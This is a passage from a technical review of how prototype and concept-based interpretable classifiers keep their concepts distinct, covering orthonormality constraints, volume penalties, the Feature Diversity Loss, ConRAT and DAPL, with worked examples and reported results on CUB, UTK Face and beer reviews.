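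Huang and colleagues argue that pushing such prototypes apart can do harm. The wings of a chipping sparrow and a field sparrow are almost the same, yet ProtoPNet trains the chipping sparrow's wing prototype not to respond to the field sparrow's wing. Huang and colleagues changed the last layer so that each prototype counts only toward its own species. The number of similar prototypes from other species rose to between 8.5 and 11.8, but accuracy and consistency also improved. The repetition may not bother a reader who looks at one species at a time, but someone trying to understand the whole model has to look at many versions of the same wing, which a single shared concept could replace.

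A within-class penalty also does not keep a prototype inside its own class. Gautam and colleagues trained ProtoVAE to classify photographs of faces as male or female and found that one male prototype lay among the images of women. They suggest that this prototype may help the network represent men with long hair.

### A hard constraint

Jia and colleagues replace the penalty with a hard constraint. In their network, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), each class c has a matrix U_c whose columns are directions u₁, …, u_K, and these must be orthonormal at every training step. The set of all such matrices is the Stiefel manifold.

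An ordinary training step would stretch the concept vectors and tilt them toward one another. Jia and colleagues therefore remove the part of the gradient that would break orthonormality, take the step, and correct the small remaining error with a QR decomposition, a standard way to turn independent vectors into orthonormal ones. The vectors can still rotate freely during training, but no two can become identical.

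For a patch with feature vector f, direction k contributes σₖ(uₖ · f)², where σₖ ≥ 0 is a learned weight. AMP takes each direction's highest value over all patches in the photograph and adds these values to get the class score. The explanation shows where in the photograph each direction responded most, and shows the training patch of that class that produces the direction's strongest response. Unlike ProtoPNet, AMP doesn't replace the direction with that patch, so the directions stay orthonormal. The training patch therefore only illustrates the direction and may not match it exactly.

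Each class starts with ten directions, and the weights σₖ determine how many it keeps. After each training step, a rule subtracts a small fixed amount from every σₖ and sets any negative result to zero, which switches that direction off. The amount is the learning rate times 0.0001, or 0.0000001 at the highest learning rate the paper reports (0.001). Training on every photograph in CUB for 100 epochs in batches of 32 would take about 37,000 steps, so the rule would reduce each σₖ by less than 0.004 in total. If the weights use that learning rate, almost all of the pruning must come from the classification loss.

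Two more terms act on the maps of where each direction responds. One penalises the entropy of each map, which measures how spread out the map is, so that directions respond to small areas. The other penalises the cosine similarity between the maps of different directions, so that the directions respond in different places.

Jia and colleagues removed these components one at a time and measured the effect on CUB, with consistency defined as in Huang and colleagues' benchmark:

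| Version of AMP | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 88.4 | 76.8 |
| Without the orthonormality constraint | 85.2 | 65.0 |
| Without the learned weights σ | 87.9 | 75.8 |
| Without the entropy term | 87.0 | 73.2 |
| Without the overlap term | 88.1 | 74.6 |

The constraint matters most. Removing the overlap term, the only one that directly compares where two concepts appear, had the smallest effect on accuracy. As with TesNet, though, consistency does not measure whether two directions detect the same part.

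A study with 50 participants addressed redundancy more directly. It measured how distinct the highlighted regions were, whether the evidence was sufficient to recognise the object, and whether the explanation was free of unnecessary entries. Jia and colleagues report that AMP did significantly better than ProtoPNet and TesNet. This suggests that people notice the difference, but the study compared whole systems and did not isolate the effect of orthonormality. Most CUB photographs activated only three of AMP's directions, and a list of three has fewer chances to repeat itself than a list of ten, whether or not the directions are orthonormal.

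### What orthonormality leaves open

Orthonormality fixes the angles between directions but doesn't determine which directions the network should use. Suppose a patch has the feature vector f = (0.8, 0.6), both weights σ equal 1, and the directions are u₁ = (1, 0) for "head" and u₂ = (0, 1) for "wing". The squared responses are 0.64 and 0.36, which sum to 1. If both directions rotate by 45°, the squared responses become 0.98 and 0.02. The total is still 1, but the explanation now assigns almost all of the evidence to one concept instead of dividing it between two.

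The same holds for any rotation, because the total response with equal weights is fᵀUUᵀf, and replacing U with UQ, where Q is a rotation, gives UQQᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ. The total depends only on the subspace that the directions span, and infinitely many orthonormal sets span the same subspace. Independent concepts had the same ambiguity. Unequal weights reduce this ambiguity. If all the weights are positive and different, the total response at every possible patch determines the directions up to their signs, but they still may not correspond to heads and wings.

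Jia and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and introduce the entropy and overlap terms to reduce it. Their class score already does part of that work, however, because it takes the maximum separately for each direction. Consider a photograph with two patches, a head with vector (1, 0) and a wing with vector (0, 1):

| Directions | Total response at the head | Total response at the wing | Class score |
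|---|---|---|---|
| Along the head and wing vectors | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Both rotated by 45° | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |

The total response at each patch is the same in both rows, but the class score is twice as high when the directions line up with the parts. Training raises the score for photographs of the correct species, so it favours these more readable directions.

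This advantage depends on the parts having orthogonal vectors. Suppose a bird has a red crown and a red belly whose vectors are 60° apart. Two orthonormal directions can't match both exactly. If one lines up with the crown, the score is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. The best orthonormal pair instead tilts each direction 15° away from its part, for a score of 1.87. Neither concept is then quite "crown" or "belly", because each has moved away from the redness the two parts share. The constraint has made the vectors more distinct but less meaningful, as independence did with beaks and talons.

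Squaring the response also discards its sign, so patches with vectors f and −f produce the same squared response. Suppose the first coordinate measures red plumage, the second measures blue plumage, and u = (1, −1)/√2. This direction contrasts red with blue, but a red patch (1, 0) and a blue patch (0, 1) both give a squared response of 0.5. AMP also squares the response when it searches for a training patch to display, so it could explain a red patch by showing the reader a blue one.

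Orthogonal directions may even retrieve the same training patch. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the training patches include (2, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 3). Each of the first two patches points exactly along one direction, but its squared response for that direction is only 4. The third patch has a longer vector and a squared response of 9 for both directions, so the reader would see the same picture twice. The overlap term discourages two directions from peaking at the same place, but it is a soft penalty with a weight of 0.01 and can't rule this out.

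### Whether a soft penalty is enough

Jia and colleagues accept that soft penalties can encourage diversity early in training, but claim that cross-entropy overpowers them later.

Random prototypes nearly satisfy the penalty, so a low value early in training is unsurprising. The penalty's effect later in training is less clear. It should become relatively stronger once the network classifies almost every training image confidently, because the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes small while the penalty keeps its full weight. But the penalty pushes nearly identical prototypes apart only weakly, so if cross-entropy did bring two together, they could stay together for a long time.

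Jia and colleagues cite two papers for their claim, but the ablation results in one of them, *ProtoVAE*, suggest the opposite. The soft penalty in *ProtoVAE* prevented a collapse that occurred without it. However, Gautam and colleagues trained that network on MNIST for only ten epochs, which may be too short for the late effects that concern Jia and colleagues to appear.

The ablation of AMP compares the hard constraint only with no constraint, so it doesn't show whether a hard constraint works better than a soft penalty. In the same paper's comparison, TesNet, which uses a soft penalty, reached 86.2% accuracy and 61.5% consistency on CUB. It had higher accuracy and lower consistency than AMP without the constraint, but the two networks differ in too many other ways to attribute either difference to the penalty.

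Even a hard constraint applies only to the prototypes. If neural collapse gave every patch of a cardinal the same vector μ, ten orthonormal prototypes would still be distinct, but none could single out a part of the bird.

The constraint may still help prevent this by changing what the classification loss rewards. With weights of 1, the squared responses of orthonormal directions to a single vector μ add up to at most ‖μ‖². Ten patches with orthogonal vectors of the same length could give a total ten times as high, because each direction could match a different patch. Without the constraint, ten duplicate prototypes could reach that total from a single patch. Under the constraint, the loss therefore rewards keeping the features of heads and wings different.

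## Spreading concepts to cover the data

Prototypes can be at right angles to one another and still leave out much of a class, such as the brown females in a class of cardinals. Kjærsgaard and colleagues raise this objection to ProtoVAE. When ProtoVAE's orthonormality penalty is at its minimum, each of a class's five prototypes is 0.89 units from their average, however widely the vectors for the class's images are spread. If the females' vectors lie ten units from the males', five prototypes placed among the males can still minimize the penalty.

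Kjærsgaard and colleagues call this kind of gap *representation bias*. Their network, PanVAE, is identical to ProtoVAE except that it replaces the orthonormality penalty with one that is lower when the prototypes of a class span a larger volume. They call the resulting prototypes *pantypes*.

### The volume penalty

Let G be the matrix of inner products between the M prototypes of a class. The square root of its determinant is the volume of the M-dimensional parallelotope (the general form of a parallelogram) that has the prototypes as its edges. The penalty is the average over the K classes of one divided by this volume:

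L = (1/K) Σₖ 1/√(det Gₖ).

For two prototypes of lengths a and b at an angle t, the diagonal entries of G are a² and b², and the other two are ab cos t. The determinant is therefore a²b² − a²b²cos²t = a²b²sin²t, and the volume is ab sin t, the area of a parallelogram.

| Length of both prototypes | Angle | Volume | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 30° | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 5° | 0.09 | 11.5 |
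| 2 | 30° | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5° | 8.7 | 0.11 |

The first three rows show the intended effect. As two prototypes become copies, the volume goes to zero and the penalty grows without limit. If their lengths are fixed, the penalty pushes them apart about 90 times as hard when the angle between them is 5° as when it is 45°. An orthogonality penalty pushes harder at 45° than at 5° and has almost no effect on near-copies.

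Longer vectors also lower the penalty, a side effect shown in the last two rows, where two long prototypes only 5° apart score better than two short ones at right angles. Length matters more as the number of prototypes grows. With five prototypes in a class, doubling all their lengths divides the class's penalty by 2⁵, or 32.

PanVAE's other loss terms only partly restrain this. They depend on the distances between images and prototypes, so moving a prototype away from the images by itself increases them. But the network can shift all the images and prototypes together, which keeps the distances the same, and the decoder can undo the shift when it draws a picture. For example, the prototypes (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) span a volume of 1. Moving both nine units along the first axis gives (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5), which span a volume of 10. This reduces the penalty by nine tenths without changing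 the distance between the prototypes.

Prototypes that are far apart can also receive an infinite penalty. For example, (1, 0) and (−1, 0) lie on one line through the origin, so they span zero volume. Subtracting the class average first, as ProtoVAE does, would not help, because the centred vectors add up to zero and therefore always span zero volume. One could instead measure the volume spanned by the differences between one prototype and each of the others, which depends only on the prototypes' relative positions.

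### Where the formula comes from

The formula comes from determinantal point processes, which are probability models for picking a varied subset from a collection. Physicists introduced them to describe fermions, particles that cannot share a state. Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, use one to choose relevant sentences that don't repeat each other for a summary of about ten news articles.

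Each sentence has a vector whose length q measures its quality and whose direction represents its content. The probability of choosing a set of sentences is proportional to the squared volume that their vectors span. For two sentences this is q₁²q₂²(1 − s²), where s is the cosine between the two directions. This favors longer vectors by design, because a longer vector means a better sentence.

In PanVAE, a prototype's length does not measure its quality, so the part of the penalty that would reward quality rewards only length. PanVAE can also lengthen its prototypes as it learns them, whereas a summariser chooses among sentences whose vectors are fixed.

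### Removing prototypes that represent nothing

With enough weight on the penalty, a prototype that the class doesn't need moves outside the data, where it still adds volume. Kjærsgaard and colleagues use this to decide how many prototypes each class should have. They start with more than enough and propose removing any prototype that is never the most similar one to a training image. In their MNIST example, this rule removed a prototype of the digit nine and kept three prototypes of the digit one, which show a right-handed slant, a left-handed slant and a horizontal base.

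The rule is lenient, however, since a single odd or mislabelled training image is enough to keep a prototype.

### How well the prototypes cover the data

PanVAE and ProtoVAE differ in only one loss term, so comparing them says more about that term than most comparisons between prototype networks do. Kjærsgaard and colleagues trained each network three times on four datasets, including CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They measured accuracy and the Davies–Bouldin index, for which lower is better:

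| Dataset | Accuracy, ProtoVAE (%) | Accuracy, PanVAE (%) | Index, ProtoVAE | Index, PanVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 99.4 | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.6 | 92.2 | 1.35 | 1.09 |
| QuickDraw | 85.6 | 85.5 | 2.57 | 1.82 |
| CelebA | 98.6 | 98.6 | 1.58 | 1.37 |

Accuracy hardly changed. The Davies–Bouldin index treats each prototype as the centre of a cluster made up of the images most similar to it. For prototypes i and j, it computes

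Rᵢⱼ = (sᵢ + sⱼ)/dᵢⱼ,

where sᵢ is the average distance from prototype i to its images and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two prototypes. It then takes the highest R for each prototype and averages these values. If two prototypes are 4 apart and their images are on average 1 away from them, the index is 2/4 = 0.5.

Because the index is a ratio of distances, stretching or shifting the whole latent space doesn't change it, so PanVAE's better scores can't come merely from longer vectors. But adding a useless prototype can improve the index. If a third prototype has no images of its own and lies 20 away from the other two, its highest R is 1/20 = 0.05. Unless empty prototypes are excluded, the average then falls from 0.5 to 0.35.

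To measure coverage more directly, Kjærsgaard and colleagues took the "bag" class of Fashion-MNIST and found the 100 images closest to each of its five prototypes. They drew the latent space in two dimensions and compared the convex hull of these images, the smallest convex shape that contains them, with the hull of the whole class. The hull of the selected images covered 77% of the class hull's area for PanVAE and 33% for ProtoVAE.

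The difference is large, but it comes from one UMAP plot of one class. UMAP is designed to keep neighbours together but does not preserve areas, so the percentages may not hold in the original 256 dimensions. A hull can also be large and mostly empty. For example, prototype images near the four corners of a square have a hull that covers almost all of it, even if none are near the middle.

Kjærsgaard and colleagues also multiplied each network's diversity penalty by 100. ProtoVAE's prototypes of shoes and bags changed little, while PanVAE's became visibly more varied. ProtoVAE's orthonormality penalty reaches its minimum once the prototypes are orthonormal, and giving it more weight doesn't move that minimum. PanVAE's volume penalty has no minimum, since a larger volume always lowers it, so whoever trains the network has to choose a weight, which controls how far the prototypes spread.

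### Faces and underrepresented groups

Coverage matters in practice because a network may do worse on people its prototypes leave out. Kjærsgaard and colleagues tested this on UTK Face, a collection of about 20,000 face photographs labelled by sex and race. White men appear in 23% of the photographs and Black women in 9%. Both networks learned separate prototypes for men and for women.

| Accuracy (%), average of three runs | ProtoVAE | PanVAE |
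|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 95.08 | 95.42 |
| White men | 96.35 | 95.21 |
| Black women | 91.67 | 94.90 |
| Gap between White men and Black women (points) | 4.69 | 0.32 |

About three quarters of the narrowing in the accuracy gap came from higher accuracy on Black women and the rest from lower accuracy on White men. Both changes are several times the standard deviation between runs, but the change in overall accuracy is within that variation.

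The prototypes also became more varied by race. Kjærsgaard and colleagues labelled each prototype with the race of the person in the nearest test photograph, then computed the entropy of the labels, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of prototypes in group i. The entropy rose from 1.26 to 1.43. If the logarithm is natural, that is equivalent to going from about 3.5 equally common groups to 4.2.

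The volume penalty doesn't refer to race, so this result depended on the photographs. Kjærsgaard and colleagues make this point using a distinction that *How to be Fair and Diverse?* (Celis, Deshpande and colleagues, 2016) draws between two kinds of diversity. *Geometric* diversity is the volume that a set of feature vectors spans, and *combinatorial* diversity is the entropy of a labelled attribute such as gender or race. A set can be high in one and low in the other.

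Celis and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 pictures of male scientists and 200 of female scientists from an image search. They drew samples of 20 to 100 pictures with a determinantal point process, using features that described small visual patterns. The samples spanned a large volume, but they were significantly less balanced by gender than samples drawn at random. Requiring equal numbers of men and women did not significantly reduce the volume, except when one gender was scarce in the collection, which left fewer pictures to choose from.

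If photographs vary more in background and pose than in skin tone, the volume penalty would spread the prototypes over backgrounds and poses. Kjærsgaard and colleagues avoided much of this by using the cropped and aligned version of UTK Face. Their result shows that the two kinds of diversity can occur together in prepared photographs. For ordinary photographs, they suggest reducing the background noise or building the sensitive attribute into the model, which requires labels.

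### Whether people see the same differences

The same problem arises for birds. A volume penalty spreads prototypes along whatever directions the latent space contains, which helps a reader only if distances in that space correspond to differences people can see. Psychologists have long disputed whether any distance can represent similarity. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts that Tversky rejected the idea in 1977 because people's judgments of similarity depend on context and are not always symmetric, while a distance is the same in both directions. Nosofsky replied in 1986 that distances can predict people's judgments very well if each dimension has a weight that depends on the context. PanVAE's volume and ProtoVAE's angles have no such weights.

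Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested ProtoPNet's similarity scores in both directions. They first asked whether patches the network scores as similar must also look similar to a person. They took correctly classified bird photographs and added noise too faint to see, changing no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. They designed the noise to make a prototype match a different part of the photograph more strongly than the part it had originally matched. In one example, a head prototype matched the bird's stomach. This worked for at least one of the top five prototypes in 99.5% of the photographs with one underlying network and in 93.0% with another.

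Training the networks to resist such noise reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 points. Ordinary photographs don't contain this noise unless someone adds it deliberately. The second experiment is more worrying because the problem it tests could occur by accident.

Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photographs of half the bird species as low-quality JPEGs and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. The network then scored uncompressed test photographs from those species as much less similar to the top prototype than the compressed versions, although the two versions look nearly the same to a person. Accuracy fell from about 80% to 45% on one network. The prototypes were partly detecting traces of compression, but the explanation showed only pieces of birds. Compressing training photographs at random, regardless of species, reduced the problem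 without eliminating it.

Two prototypes can therefore be far apart for a reason no reader can see. Suppose the photographs of one species come from two websites, only one of which compresses them. The vectors for the bird's wing may then form two distinct groups, and a volume penalty would favour a prototype in each, so the reader would see the same wing twice. PanVAE can at least decode its prototypes into pictures, so the reader might notice that they look alike, but would not learn why the network separates them.

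### Asking people

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared networks' similarity scores with people's ratings. They recruited 50 people for each of 19 studies of visual explanations. Participants in the prototype studies rated how similar each prototype was to the part of the photograph the network matched with it. For ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's scores was only 0.06.

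For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in two studies, neither significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that people and the network judge similarity differently, but this part of the evidence is weak. They were looking for a negative correlation, presumably because the most similar prototype has rank 1. If so, both results lean towards agreement between people and the network. The reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are what ten data points would give, too few for even a correlation of 0.6 to be significant.

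The explanations were persuasive even when the network was wrong. Participants believed 53.6% of ProtoPNet's incorrect predictions, compared with 73.2% of its correct ones. Ten near-identical matches might make an explanation more persuasive by looking like ten pieces of evidence, but the studies didn't vary how much the prototypes overlapped. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticizes HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which they give inconsistently, and for not showing them how strongly each prototype responded.

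More recent results are more favourable to latent distance. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) studied PIP-Net, a network whose classes share prototypes. They looked for prototypes whose best-matching patches formed separate groups in latent space, such as heads and wings, and chose the ten with the widest separation in each of three datasets. They asked 54 people whether each prototype mixed different things. Participants agreed that it did at rates of 91.7% for birds, 86.1% for cars and 70.6% for pets.

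The participants also sorted the patches of each mixed prototype into two concepts. Their sorting agreed with the groups in latent space 92% of the time for birds and 78% for cars, but only 54% for pets, possibly because those prototypes mixed more than two things. So large distances often corresponded to visible differences. But Michalski and colleagues showed people only the most extreme cases, so the results don't show whether smaller distances do too, or how often people would call an ordinary prototype mixed.

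Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, come closer to testing whether people can tell a network's concepts apart. They showed 120 people the patches that best represent a concept, along with a new image in which the network had marked four regions, and asked which region matched the concept. If two marked regions belong to concepts that look alike, people should confuse them. Participants chose correctly 69% of the time for DisParQ, which assigns each place in an image to exactly one concept, and 60% for PIP-Net. Guessing would give at most 25%. On birds, the two networks scored about the same, 65% and 64%.

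A wrong answer can also mean that a concept is hard to recognise, so the task doesn't measure overlap alone. Still, it revealed a difference between the networks on PartImageNet, a dataset of varied objects with labelled parts. Participants rated both networks' concepts as similarly inconsistent, but matched DisParQ's correctly 69% of the time and PIP-Net's only 53%.

One could also build the distance from human judgments collected before training. For *AlignFace* (2026), a measure of how similar faces look, 78 people made 8,880 judgments about which of two faces looked more like a third, and another 611 people compared faces on 20 separate attributes. A volume penalty based on such a measure would spread face prototypes along differences that people notice, but bird prototypes would need new judgments.

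## Tying concepts to different parts of the input

Several researchers keep concepts distinct by making them respond to different parts of the input, because a reader can see where in a photograph a network found a concept but can't see angles or distances in latent space. For example, one concept might respond at a bird's beak and another at its wing. Jia and colleagues used a small penalty of this kind alongside their orthonormal directions. The SLDD-Model and its relatives rely mainly on separating concepts by location.

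### The Feature Diversity Loss

*Take 5* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) introduced the SLDD-Model, short for "sparse low-dimensional decision". An ordinary convolutional network, ResNet-50 in the main experiments, turns a photograph into 2,048 feature maps. Each map is a 14 × 14 grid whose values show how strongly one learned feature responds at each place. The network averages each map to get the feature's activation, and a linear layer turns the activations into a score for each species. The final model keeps only 50 features, which serve as its concepts, and uses an average of five per species.

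The classification loss doesn't stop all five from responding to the same wing. Norrenbrock and colleagues therefore add the Feature Diversity Loss. Let mˡ be the map of feature l, f_l its activation, and w_l its weight for the predicted species. Then

ŝˡ(place) = softmax(mˡ)(place) × (f_l / max f) × (|w_l| / ‖w‖)

L_div = −Σ over places of (max over features l of ŝˡ(place)).

The softmax turns each map into positive shares that add up to 1. At each position, the loss takes the highest share among all the features. The loss is the negative sum of these shares, so training lowers it by making the sum larger.

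Consider two features and a photograph with just two places, the head and the wing, and leave out the two scaling factors for now:

| Shares of feature 1 (head, wing) | Shares of feature 2 (head, wing) | Highest share at each place | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 and 0.1 | −1.0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1.0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 and 0.9 | −1.8 |

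The loss is −1.0, its worst possible value, when two features are both on the head or both spread evenly over the whole bird. It is −1.8 when one feature is on the head and the other is on the wing. The loss therefore favors features that are concentrated as well as in different places.

The scaling factors restrict this reward to features that matter for the photograph. Suppose the second feature is on the wing but has only a tenth of the first one's activation. Its shares shrink from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.01, 0.09), which is below the first feature's shares at both places. The loss is −1.0 again, so moving a nearly absent feature does not lower it. Without the scaling factors, the loss would push a feature for a red crown to a separate location even on a bird with no red crown, and the feature might end up on a patch of background.

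### What the loss changes

Norrenbrock and colleagues define *diversity@5* to measure the effect. They take the five maps with the largest weights for the predicted species and apply the softmax to each. They then take the highest of the five values at each location, sum these over all locations, and divide by five. The result is 1 if the five features respond at five separate points and 0.2 if their maps are identical. Diversity@5 has almost the same formula as the loss, so training with the loss should raise it.

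They trained ResNet-50 on CUB with and without the loss, five times each. All figures are percentages:

| Stage | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Diversity@5 without | Diversity@5 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, every species uses all 2,048 features | 86.6 | 86.6 | 50.2 | 98.9 |
| Sparse layer, about five features per species | 81.8 | 84.0 | 46.0 | 69.9 |
| The same after fine-tuning | 85.3 | 86.5 | 43.4 | 71.9 |
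| Only 50 features in total, after fine-tuning | 83.4 | 84.0 | 46.5 | 72.6 |

The loss didn't change the accuracy of the dense model, which has so many features that duplicates do little harm. With five features per species, a duplicate takes up a fifth of the evidence, and the loss raised accuracy by 2.2 points. The gain shrank to 1.2 points after fine-tuning, which let the features adapt to the sparse layer, and to 0.6 points with 50 features. Diversity@5 fell sharply when the sparse layer replaced the dense one, probably because the method that fits this layer selects useful features regardless of where they respond.

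The 50-feature model also improved on three other datasets, from 88.1% to 90.1% on aircraft, from 91.1% to 92.0% on cars, and from 80.7% to 81.7% on NABirds, a larger bird collection. Diversity@5 rose by about 30 points on aircraft and cars and by 50 on NABirds. Two older losses that also separate feature maps did worse on CUB. With them, the 50-feature model reached 82.8% and 82.6%, less than with no such loss, and diversity@5 rose by at most six points.

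Norrenbrock and colleagues point to a positive relation between diversity@5 and accuracy, but one of their ablations shows that a model can have a high diversity@5 without the gain in accuracy. When they removed the factor f_l / max f from the loss, the 50-feature model on CUB had a diversity@5 of 73.3%, slightly higher than with the full loss, but its accuracy was 83.4%, the same as without any diversity loss. On aircraft and cars, this version kept about half of the gain in accuracy. So it matters which features the loss separates, and a high diversity@5 doesn't show that it separated the right ones.

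The diversity loss also has a narrow range of useful weights. At a tenth of the chosen weight, diversity@5 on CUB rose only from 46.5% to 48.6% and accuracy didn't improve. At ten times the chosen weight, the loss dominated training.

### Large activations and empty backgrounds

The softmax makes both the loss and diversity@5 depend on the size of the values in the maps. Take five maps on a 14 × 14 grid, each with a value of 1 at a different place and 0 everywhere else. The five features are perfectly separated, but the softmax gives each peak a share of only 0.014 and every other place 0.005, so diversity@5 is 0.21, almost the worst possible score. If the peaks have a value of 10 instead, diversity@5 is 0.99.

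A network can therefore reduce the loss by multiplying all its maps by ten and dividing the weights of its linear layer by ten. This changes neither the predictions nor the location of any feature. The rescaling is the reverse of the shrinking that lets a network reduce an L1 penalty.

*QPM* (2025), which presents a successor to the SLDD-Model, reports that PIP-Net's features scored only 20.5% on diversity@5, where the minimum is 20%, even though they are very local by design. *QPM* therefore uses SID@5 (scale-invariant diversity), which divides each map by its average absolute value before applying the softmax. PIP-Net scores 99.1% on this measure. The SLDD-Model scores 88.2% and an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 57.7%, so larger activations can't explain all of the SLDD-Model's improvement.

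Correcting for scale doesn't tell us whether the separate places are on the bird. Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026), in *DINO-QPM*, used the Feature Diversity Loss with DINOv2, a large vision network trained without labels, whose weights they left unchanged. They also measured *Plausibility*, the share of the features' weighted activation that falls on the bird or just around its outline. Their dense model had a SID@5 of 91.8%, but its Plausibility was only 32.7%. About two thirds of the activation was on the background. (The two figures don't cover quite the same features, since Plausibility includes all 512 and SID@5 only the top five.)

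The final model used 50 selected features, and an L1 penalty on the maps reduced scattered responses. Its SID@5 was nearly the same as the dense model's, at 90.1%, but its Plausibility was 95.0%, and its accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 78.1% for the dense model. By SID@5 alone, the dense model would have ranked slightly higher, although its features responded mostly to sky, leaves and branches.

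### Separate words in a review

The same idea works for text, where a place is a position in a sequence of words. *Rationalization through Concepts* (Antognini and Faltings, 2021) introduced ConRAT, a self-explaining network designed to meet the three requirements of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. Its concepts are short quotations from the text. In a beer review, one concept might be the words about the beer's colour and another the words about its smell.

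For each of K concepts, the network scores every position in the review, picks a starting position, and selects the span of ℓ words that begins there. A second component determines whether the concept is present, since not every review mentions the smell. The network then computes each span's contribution to the prediction and adds these up with one learned weight per concept.

Two penalties keep the concepts apart. Let M be a matrix with one row per concept and one column per word, with a 1 wherever the concept selects the word. The first penalty is

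‖MMᵀ − ℓI‖²,

which has the same form as the orthogonality penalty on prototypes but applies to selected words. Each entry of MMᵀ off the diagonal counts the words that two concepts share. If two 20-word spans share five words, the penalty is 5² + 5² = 50. If they share all 20 words, it is 800.

Two spans can also express the same idea in different words, as when a reviewer writes "lots of lemon" at the start and "very citrusy" at the end. The second penalty is the average cosine similarity between the concepts' internal representations, so it can discourage this repetition too if the network represents the two phrases similarly.

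Antognini and Faltings trained ConRAT to predict whether a review's overall rating was positive, then compared its concepts with 994 reviews in which people had marked the sentences about appearance, aroma, palate, taste and overall impression. They trained ten concepts, kept the five that overlapped least, and matched each by hand to the closest of these aspects. With 20-word spans, 50.0% of the selected words were in sentences marked for the right aspect, and they made up 42.0% of those sentences. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 44.9%. The best competing method scored 34.8%, even though Antognini and Faltings had trained it separately on people's ratings of each aspect.

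This is impressive for a network that never saw the aspect ratings. But half of the quoted words were outside the right sentences, and the advantage fell to 2.5 points with ten-word spans. It disappeared with five-word spans, where ConRAT scored 17.5% and its competitor 18.1%.

An ablation with five concepts of ten words each tested the penalties:

| Version | Sentiment accuracy (%) | Selected words in the right sentences (%) | F1 (%) |
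|---|---|---|---|
| Full ConRAT | 89.6 | 47.6 | 26.9 |
| Without the penalty on shared words | 91.1 | 31.5 | 18.4 |
| Without the cosine penalty | 90.9 | 34.5 | 17.0 |
| All concepts always counted as present | 89.7 | 43.1 | 21.4 |

The two penalties brought the concepts much closer to the ones people had marked, and neither was enough alone. They also lowered accuracy by more than a point, whereas the Feature Diversity Loss had raised it. Antognini and Faltings attribute the higher accuracy without penalties to spurious correlations, but they don't test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the sentence with the reviewer's overall verdict probably predicts the rating best, so a network may do better if several concepts include it.

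A review has limited room for separate concepts, unlike latent space. The average beer review is 184 words long, so even ten 20-word spans must overlap, and 20 spans would need 400 words. With 20 concepts, F1 fell to 32.8%, even though Antognini and Faltings kept only the five that overlapped least. They suggest that concepts about beer may overlap naturally, in which case keeping the least overlapping ones discards some of the best.

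Concepts that select different parts of the input also don't necessarily capture different kinds of evidence. In an experiment on Amazon reviews, Antognini and Faltings wanted one concept to capture the evidence for the prediction and another to capture the evidence against it. When they trained only two concepts, the F1 for the evidence against the prediction was just 6.5%. It rose to 23.6% when they trained six concepts and kept the two least alike.

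In another test, people saw only the quoted words from beer reviews and guessed both the aspect and whether the opinion was positive. They guessed correctly more often with ConRAT's concepts than with those of the four other methods. For every method, people made the most errors on aroma and palate, possibly because they confused these with taste. Readers can still think that quotations from separate sentences are about the same thing.

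### One attention head per prototype

Lin and Wright proposed Diversity-Aware Prototype Learning (DAPL) in response to the duplicate prototypes in ProtoPNet. They build the separation between prototypes into the network with self-attention instead of relying mainly on a penalty. Self-attention recomputes the vector at each place as a weighted mixture of information from all places. DAPL uses ten attention heads, which are copies of this mechanism with separate weights, and each head produces its own grid of 16-number vectors. Each species has ten prototypes, one for each head, and the network compares each prototype only with its own head's grid.

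The reasoning is that attention heads tend to specialise, so prototypes tied to different heads should specialise too. Lin and Wright describe this at one point as a guarantee, but their appendix acknowledges that the prototypes may still converge. They therefore add a contrastive term. For each head, it compares the similarity s₁ to one of the head's own prototypes with the similarity s₂ to a prototype that belongs to another head, and charges

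max(0, margin − s₁ + s₂).

With a margin of 1, similarities of 4.0 and 3.5 cost 0.5, and similarities of 4.0 and 2.0 cost nothing.

The contrastive term doesn't measure where in the photograph the prototypes respond, so it can fail to penalize duplicates. For example, the first head might represent a cardinal's wing by the vector (1, 0) and the second head might represent the same wing by (0, 1). If each head's prototype equals its own vector for the wing, each head matches its own prototype perfectly and the other head's poorly. The term can then be zero even though both prototypes highlight the same wing.

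A third component, the foreground term, penalises a prototype if too much of its response falls outside the bird. It needs an outline of the bird in every training photograph, which CUB provides. Lin and Wright found that accuracy was highest, at 82.0%, when up to a quarter of a prototype's response could fall on the background without a penalty. A strict limit gave lower accuracy, possibly because useful features often lie along the bird's outline.

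### Measuring coverage and diversity of parts

Lin and Wright assess the prototypes with two scores based on annotated parts of the bird. They assign a prototype to a part if its response covers more than 20% of that part.

*Coverage* combines the share of prototypes assigned to at least one part with the share of parts that have at least one prototype. It is the F1 score of the two, so it is high only if both are high.

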